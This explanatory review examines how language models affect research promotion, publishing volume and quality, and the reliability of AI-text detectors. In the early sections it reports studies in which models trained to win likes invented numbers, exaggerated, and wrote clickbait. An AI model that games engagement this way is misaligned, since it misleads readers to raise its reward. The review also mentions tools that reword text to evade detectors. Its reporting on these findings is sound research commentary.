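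El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the post that most of the simulated users preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the users thought of the posts.

The study, which El and Zou presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is best known for finding that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures describe Qwen after training with text feedback. The engagement gain means that simulated users preferred its posts to the untrained model's in 57.5% of direct comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts across the 1,024 test articles.

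A post counted as disinformation if it contained a number that wasn't in the article. In one case, an article reported that a bombing in Pakistan had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, giving GPT-4o-mini only each user's age, sex, education and income, and whether they lived in a city.

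| Model and training method | Audience | Win rate against untrained model | Posts with invented numbers, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Personalities | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Personalities | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Personalities | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | Personalities | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
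| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Demographics | 52.4% | 2.70% → 2.38% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Demographics | 55.7% | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Demographics | 55.1% | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Llama, text feedback | Demographics | 55.8% | 5.86% → 5.66% |

All eight trained versions won more likes than the untrained models, but only three invented numbers more often. The "before" figures differ between the audiences even though an untrained model has learned nothing from either. This difference gives a sense of how much the results vary by chance. For Llama it is 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as its biggest fall after training. The rise for Qwen with text feedback looks more reliable because it appeared with both audiences.

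El and Zou's social media results do not fully support their conclusion that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment", meaning that models behave worse as they get better at winning. The evidence is more consistent for two other tasks, in which the trained models wrote more misleading sales pitches and more populist campaign statements.

The study did not test posts about research, and its measure would miss the most common faults in such posts. A post that turned a correlation into a cause, or applied a mouse study to people, would pass as long as it added no numbers. Real readers may also react differently from simulated ones because, as El and Zou point out, people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. This seems especially likely when specialists read about their own field. El and Zou compared their simulation with real people only for sales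 pitches, where people chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time.

Training on real clicks produced a clearer case of clickbait. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes models trained on A/B tests, in which a website shows different readers different headlines for the same story and records which does best. After ordinary training, the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. It is unlikely that so many of the stories were shocking. The tested headlines came from Upworthy, according to slides by Sudhir of Yale University. Upworthy became famous for emotional headlines, so its readers may have rewarded this style more than people who follow research would.

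Companies have a commercial reason to train models this way. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports data on 34,849 advertisers, some of whom got an ad-writing model trained on feedback. Ads from that group drew significantly more engagement, although Facebook did not show them significantly more often. This is much better field evidence than anything on research posts, but it doesn't show whether the ads became less truthful.

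### Attention without clickbait

Some researchers reply that a model can write promotions that are both eye-catching and accurate if developers ask it for both. The British trial of press releases supports them, since more careful causal wording did not reduce news coverage. But journalists decided what to cover in that trial, and they may be harder to impress than people scrolling through a feed.

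In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) argue that clickbait differs from good headline writing only in degree. Journalists have always used questions, surprising facts and hints of more to come. These devices become clickbait when they go further than the story justifies, so a developer could allow them up to that point.

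To do this, Aperstein and colleagues added two small models that guide a language model as it writes. At each step, they score every candidate for the next word or word fragment:

score = language model's own preference + λ₁ × desired devices − λ₂ × clickbait

Setting λ₂ to zero turns off the clickbait control. The scoring resembles the weighted sum in *AutoPR*, except that it applies during writing and subtracts points for clickbait.

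The five headlines that Aperstein and colleagues print with the control off and on don't support their case very well. One plain headline was about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the control off, the system turned this into a question about what was behind the deal. With it on, the system left out the amount and wrote "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which hints at a problem the original headline doesn't mention. The system added the phrases "Behind Closed Doors" and "Encryption Secrets" to another plain headline, about a government dispute over encryption, only when the control was on.

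The clickbait scorer's training may explain this. It was trained on Reuters headlines and clickbait versions written by GPT-4o-mini. It distinguished the two almost perfectly, but that is an easy test, and most real headlines fall somewhere in between. The scorer also takes only the headline as input, so it can detect the style of clickbait but not whether the story justifies a dramatic claim.

Aperstein and colleagues did not measure clicks or ask readers to judge the headlines, and they leave social media posts to future work. Their idea is plausible, but they haven't yet shown that it keeps the extra attention.

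The study of Upworthy headlines offers the best evidence that the two aims are compatible. The researchers had a model propose reasons why some headlines did better than others, check them against the test results, and use the confirmed ones to guide its training. ARF, an advertising research organisation, summarises the result as higher engagement without clickbait, based on more than 23,000 tested headlines. But a headline can avoid words like "shocking" and still misreport a study. For posts about research, the penalty would have to depend on how each claim compares with the paper. The claim-checking software that researchers have tried on summaries could make that comparison.

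### An experiment with real posts

To settle whether automated promotion turns into clickbait, researchers would need four posts about each of several hundred papers. One of the paper's authors would write the first post, and three different models would write the others. The first model would be instructed only to be accurate. The second would learn from likes, and the third would also learn from likes but lose points for every claim the paper doesn't support.

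All four posts would use the same picture and length limit, and the researchers would distribute them randomly across many accounts. The test would need several rounds, because the two learning models might start to exaggerate only after they had data on what readers reward.

Specialists who didn't know who had written each post would then compare its claims with the evidence in the full paper. Comparing the post with the paper's wording alone would not be enough, because papers can exaggerate too, and developers have begun to optimise how papers are worded. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that rewrites papers to score well on criteria that predict citations. The system is meant to leave the science unchanged, and experts preferred its versions 79% of the time.

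The most useful comparison would be between the two models that learn from likes. If the penalty removed the exaggeration and most of the extra engagement remained, publishers could have both accuracy and engagement. Exaggeration had been producing the extra engagement if most of it disappeared along with the exaggeration.

If 20% of the accuracy-only posts exaggerated, researchers would need roughly 290 posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. That is almost 30 times as many papers as in the RedNote test. Some readers would see exaggerated claims, so the researchers should leave out medical papers and correct misleading posts afterwards. Springer Nature already sells authors ready-made posts and could run much of this experiment by randomizing which version consenting authors receive.

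## Whether there is more research text and whether it is worse

Even an accurate post can go unnoticed if language models add enough poor text around it. The best available counts of research text are of papers, which summaries and posts are based on.

### arXiv's submissions

arXiv, the largest preprint server, covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. In a statement of 1 October, Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took about eight years to double, then almost doubled again in two. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate of just under 10% a year, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. The actual number was 63% higher.

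arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, even though it had just limited each submitter to two papers a month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Boboris attributes the growth partly to AI tools, but other causes contribute too. arXiv was growing fast long before ChatGPT, from roughly 300 papers in 1991 to about 244,000 in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). Some of the growth comes from researchers who used to send their work only to journals. Research about AI is also growing quickly. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post criticising arXiv's new limit, notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years.

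Nobody appears to publish a similar count of summaries and posts about papers. Publishers sometimes announce how many summaries they have made, but there is no public record of chatbots' answers. The number of these texts could easily grow faster than the number of papers, because one paper can have any number of them. If 100 papers with two short texts each become 200 papers with six each, the number of papers doubles but the number of short texts rises from 200 to 1,200.

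### Output after scientists adopt language models

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much more scientists write once they use these models. They collected about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a server for social science and law.

To identify users, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the vocabulary of the rewrites with that of the originals. They then searched later abstracts for the model's typical vocabulary. They counted an author as a user from the month this method first flagged one of their abstracts. They excluded the main AI subfields to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results, and compared users' output with that of similar authors whose abstracts were never flagged.

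Users' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For researchers with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. The pattern makes sense if the tools help most the researchers who take longest to write in English, although names are a crude guide to first language.

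People who adopt a new tool may differ from people who don't. A researcher who has just become more ambitious, or who has several projects nearly finished, might start using a language model and also publish more, without one causing the other. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown causation.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more specific problem in how the study dated adoption. If the detector flags each paper with a probability of 10%, an author with five papers in a month has a 41% chance of having at least one flagged, compared with 10% for an author with one paper. An author's first flag therefore tends to come in a month with many papers. The month before has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to have few papers, and the study used it as the baseline.

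If a detector flags one paper in five at random, then under the usual statistical assumptions, authors who average one paper a month and never change will average only 0.8 papers in the month before their first flag. When they return to their normal rate, their output seems to rise by 25%.

Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis with flags that were unrelated to language model use. The table shows their average results, converted to percentages.

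| What counted as the sign of adoption | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The language-model detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The detector, applied to papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |

A method that finds a 45% rise after authors first use the word "data", "paper" or "find" can't establish that language models caused a rise of similar size. But the comparison with these ordinary words overstates the problem, because the size of the false effect depends on how often the method flags papers.

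Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the false effect existed and set out to measure it. When they made the random flag as frequent as the detector's, the detector still showed about 13% more output. They also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022, which avoids the quiet month. Output rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% with a stricter threshold for flagging. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. However, the comparison between 2022 and 2024 has no control group, so it includes any general rise in output over that period.

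Their most cautious test compared new users with authors who had published equally often that month but had no flagged papers yet, including some who would get one later. They found a difference of about 7%, which they regard as a lower limit. The original 36% for arXiv is therefore probably too high, but users do seem to have become somewhat more productive. None of these tests rules out that ambition led authors both to write more papers and to start using the new tool.

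These figures also account for only part of arXiv's recent growth. If every author had produced 36% more than the old trend, arXiv would have received about 33,600 papers in September 2026 instead of 40,363. The study's data end in June 2024, and scientists have since gained models that can carry out analyses as well as write them up.

### Style as a clue to quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether polished writing still helps readers recognise good work. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. They treated a preprint as good if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

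More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers the detector didn't flag, but a lower chance among those it did. The same was true of promotional language.

Publication is a rough measure of quality, and a preprint from early 2024 had only a few months to get published. The researchers allowed for the month of posting, and they found the same pattern in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, where they could use reviewers' scores instead of publication.

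This matters to anyone who uses style to decide what to read. Suppose 60% of human-written papers in elaborate prose are good, compared with 40% of those in plain prose, and these figures are reversed for machine-edited papers. If a reader sees equal numbers of all four kinds and can't tell which ones a model edited, half of the elaborate papers and half of the plain ones will be good, so style won't help the reader pick the good ones.

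Readers of a machine-written summary don't see the authors' style, so they have to judge the reported methods and results, if the summary includes them.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will fall back on the reputation of authors and their universities. This would hurt the researchers who gain the most from help with English, since many of them work at less famous institutions.

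The study's results on how people find papers are more encouraging. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. People who reached arXiv through Bing then opened books 26.3% more often, relative to people who came from Google, and also opened newer and less-cited work. Not everyone who came from Bing had used the chatbot, but the result is evidence against the fear that AI search will only send readers to famous papers. AI may still narrow what scientists choose to study. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an analysis of 41 million papers that linked the use of AI to narrower topics, as well as to higher output and more citations.

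### Submissions to one management journal

Unlike a preprint server, a journal also has records of its editors' decisions, including those on papers it never published. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions made between January 2021 and February 2026 to *Organization Science*, a leading management journal that they help to edit.

Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. Gartenberg and colleagues describe this as the rise since ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT was already available for about a year of the earlier period. Abstracts with more signs of machine text accounted for all of the growth, while the number with little or no sign of it fell over the same years.

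The researchers scored each abstract with the Pangram detector. The score, from 0 to 100%, indicates how strongly a text shows signs of machine writing. It isn't the exact share of words written by a machine. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| Detector score | Submissions | Rejected without outside review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
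| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a small amount of machine text received an invitation to revise, the usual step before acceptance, about as often as papers with none, while papers with a lot of it received one much less often. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors were judging the research, because most of them probably didn't recognise the text as machine-written. If some did recognise it and disliked it, the gap would overstate the difference in quality.

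The abstracts also became harder to read. By January 2026 the average Flesch score was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. Abstracts with higher detector scores had more jargon, longer words, less hedging and more specifics, such as numbers. Gartenberg and colleagues call this a decline in writing quality. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose was a good sign in papers without machine text, so a lower Flesch score doesn't show that the research is worse, and the editors' decisions are better evidence.

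But those decisions don't show that using a language model makes a paper worse. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, the detector score no longer had a significant effect on the outcome. The most likely explanation is that authors who submit weaker papers also rely more on language models, though this comparison used fewer papers and could have missed a real effect. Authors who hoped the tools would help them get published seem to have gained little, including teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries, whose papers editors already rejected more often.

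The study also tested whether the increase was largest where universities put the most weight on paper counts, as Bergstrom and Peiris would expect. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified the 48 schools whose output in those journals had risen the most since then, and matched them with 48 others that had published similar amounts before 2005.

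After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded to the ranking each sent the journal about 0.1 more submissions a month than the others, or roughly one extra paper a year. Almost all of the difference came from submissions whose abstracts had a detector score above 15%. The result weakened when the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and past publication patterns are only an indirect measure of what a school rewards. Still, the result supports the view that incentives and easier writing together increase submissions, since all 96 schools had access to the same tools.

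To handle the extra papers, the journal went from six deputy editors to 11 and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Thorp's editorial about rising costs at *Science* lacked this kind of evidence.

### Why faster tools can produce thinner papers

Language models may not give scientists the extra time to think that many hope to gain by handing over the tedious parts of writing a paper. Duede and colleagues use a model to explain why this may be true even of tools that are free and make no errors.

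The idea comes from the study of how animals look for food. An animal eating berries from a bush finds them more slowly as the bush empties. It does best to leave when its rate of finding berries falls to its average for the whole day, including time spent walking between bushes. If the bushes are closer together, that average goes up, so the animal should leave each bush sooner, with more berries still on it.

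In the model, a scientist spends a fixed time exploring an idea and then learns how valuable it is. The scientist can drop the idea or develop it. Developing it starts with required work, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript, without which there is no paper. After that comes optional work, such as follow-up experiments and extra checks, which improves the paper by less and less as time goes on. The scientist should stop when

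value of the project × improvement from a little more time = average return on the scientist's time

Anything that speeds up research raises the right-hand side, because the scientist could do something more useful with the next month. If the tools speed up exploring or the required work, the scientist stops earlier and each paper is less thorough. If they speed up the optional work, each month of it achieves more, which outweighs the higher value of the scientist's time, and papers become more thorough.

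In a simple case, all projects are equally valuable, exploring and required work together take nine months, and *b* months of optional work bring a paper to *b* / (*b* + 4) of its full potential, so four months would get it halfway. The best amount of optional work is then the square root of 4 × 9, or six months. The table shows what happens over ten years when different parts of the work get faster.

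| | Exploring and required work | Optional work | Share of potential reached | Papers in ten years | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without language models | 9 months | 6 months | 60% | 8 | 4.8 |
| Faster exploring and required work | 4 months | 4 months | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Optional work four times as fast | 9 months | 3 months | 75% | 10 | 7.5 |
| Everything four times as fast | 2¼ months | 1½ months | 60% | 32 | 19.2 |

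The total value is the number of papers times the share of its potential that each one reaches. It rises in every case, so the model does not predict that science as a whole gets worse. But the total is the same in the second and third rows, although the second has 15 papers and the third has ten. The scientist may not mind the difference, but readers in the second case have to read 50% more papers to learn the same amount.

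The last row matches Avasthi's argument against treating high output as a sign of slop. Somebody with AI tools and automated laboratory equipment can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and Avasthi considers this real science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. If the tools speed up checking as much as drafting, there will be far more papers, but they needn't be less thorough.

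How many ideas turn into papers also depends on which part of research the tools speed up. Duede and colleagues show that if exploring gets faster, scientists become choosier, because starting again takes less time. If the required work gets faster, scientists publish weaker projects that they would once have dropped. Duede and colleagues expect the first effect in some technical fields and the second in fields that depend on fieldwork, where collecting data stays slow but writing it up gets faster.

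The model treats rewards as fixed, and in the simple case a different reward reverses the result. Under Bergstrom's proposal to judge scientists on their five best papers, a sixth paper in ten years would bring no reward, so a scientist could spend 24 months on each of five. Without language models, exploring and required work would take nine of those months, and the other 15 would bring each paper to 79% of its potential. With the faster tools, that work would take only four months, and the remaining 20 would bring each paper to 83%.

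A fixed fee for each submission would also help. Like extra required work, it would make thin papers less worthwhile, but it would also keep out researchers who can't pay. Scientists asked to keep their old standards would lose little total value in this example. Someone with the faster tools who still did six months of optional work would produce 12 papers at 60%, for a total value of 7.2 instead of 7.5. But a university that counted papers would see 12 instead of 15.

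Duede and colleagues offer no data to test the model. The extra submissions from schools that responded to the Dallas ranking are consistent with it, but nobody has measured whether individual scientists now spend less time improving each paper.

### More papers and more good papers

There is strong evidence that the number of papers is growing faster than before. The evidence that their average quality is falling is weaker, because it comes mostly from a few journals and fields. There is hardly any direct evidence on the number of good papers, which can rise even while average quality falls.

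Editors at *Organization Science* invited revisions of 430 of the 3,525 submissions with AI-detector scores below 30% (12.2%) and 55 of the 1,190 with higher scores (4.6%). If none of those 1,190 papers would have existed without language models, the journal gained 55 papers worth revising because of the tools, while its overall rate of invitations fell from 12.2% to 10.3%. Editors went through about 22 submissions to find each of those 55 papers, compared with about eight for each of the others. The true gain is probably smaller, since some authors would have written their papers anyway.

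In one area of health research, a huge increase in papers seems to have added very little. The US government's NHANES survey publishes data on the health and diet of thousands of people, which anyone can search for links between, for example, a nutrient and a disease. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites a finding that papers testing one such link at a time became about 47 times as frequent around the time language models became widely available. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another analysis, which found that 411 of 3,465 NHANES papers were effectively redundant.

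*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on research that people largely hand over to AI, predicts that the flood will consist mostly of papers that are technically sound but that nobody needed. These are harder to filter out than flawed papers because a reviewer can't point to a mistake. The figures on NHANES papers don't show that language models wrote them, because free data and a standard template also make such papers easy to produce by hand.

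Submissions to arXiv almost doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, so the number of good papers fell only if the share worth reading dropped by about half, for example from 20% to 10%. The drop calculated for *Organization Science*, from 12.2% to 10.3%, is much smaller. One management journal is a poor guide to physics or computer science, but unless quality on arXiv has fallen far more steeply, it now receives more good papers than it did two years ago, along with many more that aren't worth reading.

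## What software can detect in machine-written research text

Gartenberg and colleagues sorted journal submissions by a detector's score, and Kusumegi and colleagues identified users of language models from the words in their abstracts. Both results depend on software that recognises machine-written text. This software can classify a single text, which an editor needs before questioning an author. It can also estimate the share of texts in a large collection that show signs of a language model, without identifying which ones. Estimating a share is easier because researchers can measure how often the same signs appeared before ChatGPT and subtract that rate.

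### How detectors judge one text

A probability-based detector uses a language model to measure how predictable each word of a text is. Language models tend to produce likely words, so the detector rates very predictable text as more likely to be machine-written. Binoculars, one of the better free detectors, compares how predictable the text is under two related models. A trained classifier instead learns from many labelled examples which vocabulary and phrasing separate human text from machine text. Pangram, the commercial detector that Gartenberg and colleagues used, is a classifier.

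Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written. A lower cut-off catches more machine-written text but also raises the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags.

In a test within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Gao, Howard and colleagues gave it the titles of 50 papers from leading medical journals and asked it for abstracts (*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, 2023). ChatGPT had no access to the papers, so it made up the results. A free detector built for a much older model caught 86% of ChatGPT's abstracts and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones. Members of the research team caught 68% and wrongly flagged 14%. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning specialists also struggled to tell the difference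 in a later experiment.

The detector's results look better than they should because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same abstracts, 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 100. A quarter of the made-up abstracts scored below 13, so a cut-off of 50 would have missed at least that quarter.

### How many flags are wrong

The probability that a flagged abstract was written by a model depends on both the detector's error rates and how common machine-written abstracts are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 abstracts are machine-written, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 machine-written abstracts and 45 human-written ones, so a third of its 135 flags are wrong. With the same detector, that share rises steeply as machine-written abstracts become rarer.

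| Machine-written abstracts out of 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

A low false positive rate therefore matters more than a high catch rate if a flag can harm an author.

### Tests on research abstracts

Detectors differ widely in how often they flag human writing as machine-written. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three popular detectors on 72 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero flagged none of them, ZeroGPT flagged 16.7% and DetectGPT flagged 31.9%. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT also missed about half of the abstracts that two language models had written from the papers' titles, while GPTZero missed about 3%. DetectGPT's claimed accuracy is 99%, but it was right only 55% of the time in this test.

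Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026). They also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash reword each abstract and write a new one from the full article, then ran the texts through a commercial tool that rewords text to evade detectors. The ranges in the table cover papers from 2013–15 and 2023–25.

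| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Abstracts that Gemini reworded | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| Abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| Gemini's texts after the evasion tool | 2–3% | 4% |

Both detectors were good at recognising abstracts that a model had written from scratch, but they caught almost none once the evasion tool had disguised them. Karr and colleagues conclude that an author who openly uses a model to polish a draft is more likely to get into trouble than one who has a model write everything and then disguises it. They didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still described the research correctly, so the tool may have made them less accurate.

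Karr and colleagues also report that Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent original abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, which they take as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly. It is more likely that many of the recent authors had used a language model, because neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–15. If Pangram wrongly flagged even a tenth of human-written abstracts in these fields, it would almost certainly have flagged at least one of those 152. Human writing in these fields may also have changed since then.

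### Edited text and second-language writers

Many authors write an abstract themselves and then have a model improve the English. Software that flags such an abstract is right that a model chose some of the words, but the flag doesn't show who did the research or had the ideas. Karr and colleagues' rewording test gives some idea of how often software flags these abstracts, though it probably overstates the risk for light editing. They asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

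People writing in a second language are the most likely to want machine help, but early detectors often flagged their work even when they wrote without it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of English-exam essays by Chinese students but rarely flagged native speakers' texts. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable.

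*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on a much larger collection, 135,389 documents by second-language authors, each before and after professional editing. On documents from 2018–2022, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple detector based on word probabilities. The 100% rate reflects a badly chosen cut-off, and the collection has no documents by native speakers for comparison, so these rates don't show bias against second-language writers in particular.

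Comparing drafts with their edited versions is more informative because the author and content stay the same. Human editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. These detectors evidently responded to style as well as to whether a machine was involved. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the company that did the editing.

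With better detectors, non-native speakers may now be at a disadvantage mainly when they use AI to edit their text. In Pratama's test, GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts by native or non-native speakers. After ChatGPT or Gemini had polished them, it labelled 25% of the non-native speakers' abstracts as entirely machine-written, compared with 11% of the native speakers'. One plausible reason is that the models changed more of the non-native speakers' wording. Each group had only 72 polished texts.

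Pratama also sorted authors by the country of their institution. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise a similar study for doing the same, since many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking a language other than English. In the study they criticise, detectors classified 97–100% of human-written letters to journals as human, but flagged 75–85% of them after ChatGPT polished them.

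### Detectors and new models

A classifier learns to recognize text from the models in its training data, and new models may write differently. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how much this affects detection. They used 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the journal *PNAS*. Then they trained their own detectors and set each cut-off to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

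Detectors trained on the model they were judging caught nearly all of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites for each of 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors. But they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026. These two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. A detector can therefore work well for years and then fail on a newly released model. A company could get some warning by comparing the new model's vocabulary with that of its earlier models.

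Training detectors on every model still leaves errors. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a single detector on all 23 models, and it had a wrong-flag rate of only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. They also ran 23 specialised detectors side by side and flagged an abstract if any of them did, which raised the rate of wrong flags from 1% for each detector to 11.9% for the group. The trade-off shrank when they adjusted the 23 detectors to produce about as few wrong flags as the single one. The group still caught 99.3% of rewrites for the typical model and missed only a sixth of Muse-Glimmer's.

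Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The share of machine-rewritten abstracts it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. In the earlier example of 1,000 abstracts, 100 of them machine-written, a detector with these error rates would probably flag none of the 900 human-written ones. It would catch about 94 of the other 100 if GPT-5 had rewritten them, but only about 20 if Muse-Glimmer had. A flag is therefore strong evidence that a model reworded the text, but a missing flag is only weak evidence that none did. Pangram retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, so its successor needs a new test.

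### Why short posts are harder

Most tests use abstracts or essays, but a social media post may have only 40 words. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why length matters so much to a probability-based detector. Its score is an average over all the tokens (words or word fragments) in the text, and an average of a few values varies more than an average of many. If the typical score of human text stays the same at every length, the false positive rate at a length of *n* tokens is

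false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n* / *n*₀))

Here *n*₀ is the text length used to set the cut-off, *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the cut-off exceeds the average human score at that length, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A cut-off that flags 1% of 200-token human texts is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. At 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same cut-off is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and flags 12% of human texts.

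Janga and Zhan checked this on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, and on text from two small open models. The table gives their results for Binoculars, the best of the three detectors they tried. For the middle column, they set a separate cut-off for each text length, meant to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. For the last column, they used the 200-token cut-off at every length.

| Length | Machine texts caught, with a new cut-off | Human texts wrongly flagged, with the 200-token cut-off |
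|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 tokens | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 tokens | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 tokens | 59.1% | 6.8% |

Choosing a new cut-off protects human authors from being wrongly flagged, but short texts still contain too little evidence for reliable detection. Binoculars missed almost four in five machine-written texts at a length of 50 tokens, or about 40 words. Janga and Zhan estimate that a simpler detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine-written texts.

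Commercial detectors may do better than these free ones, but short text is also a problem for detectors that don't take averages. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector tested, including a trained classifier, got worse as essays shrank from about 300 words to 50. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, suggests a minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The ACM's 100-word summaries and most abstracts are far below that minimum.

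### Estimating the share in a large collection

Forty words are too few to show whether a person or a language model wrote them, but software can detect the use of models across a million abstracts. Language models use some words, such as "delves" and "potential", more often than scientists used to. If these words suddenly become more common across a whole literature, researchers can use the increase to estimate how many papers were written or edited with a model.

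In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) compared word use in 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, published between 2017 and 2025, with the use they would expect if language models didn't exist. From the use of "these" in 2018–2022, they projected that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word, but 50% did.

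Earlier studies usually took the difference, 17 percentage points, as their estimate. That is too low, because a model may also have edited some of the 33% of abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, and counting that word can't detect those edits. Model use can show up only among the other 67%, so the estimate rises to 17 out of 67, or 25%.

Even this is only a lower bound, since it assumes that every abstract a model has edited contains "these". The full formula is

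share of papers with model use = (observed − expected) / (frequency in papers with model use − expected)

If only 60% of the abstracts that a model had edited contained "these", the share of edited abstracts would be 17 / (60 − 33), or 63%. Nobody can observe that 60% directly. Other researchers have tried to measure it by having models write sample texts, but the result depends heavily on the models and prompts. Two such studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the share of edited abstracts at 18% and 35%.

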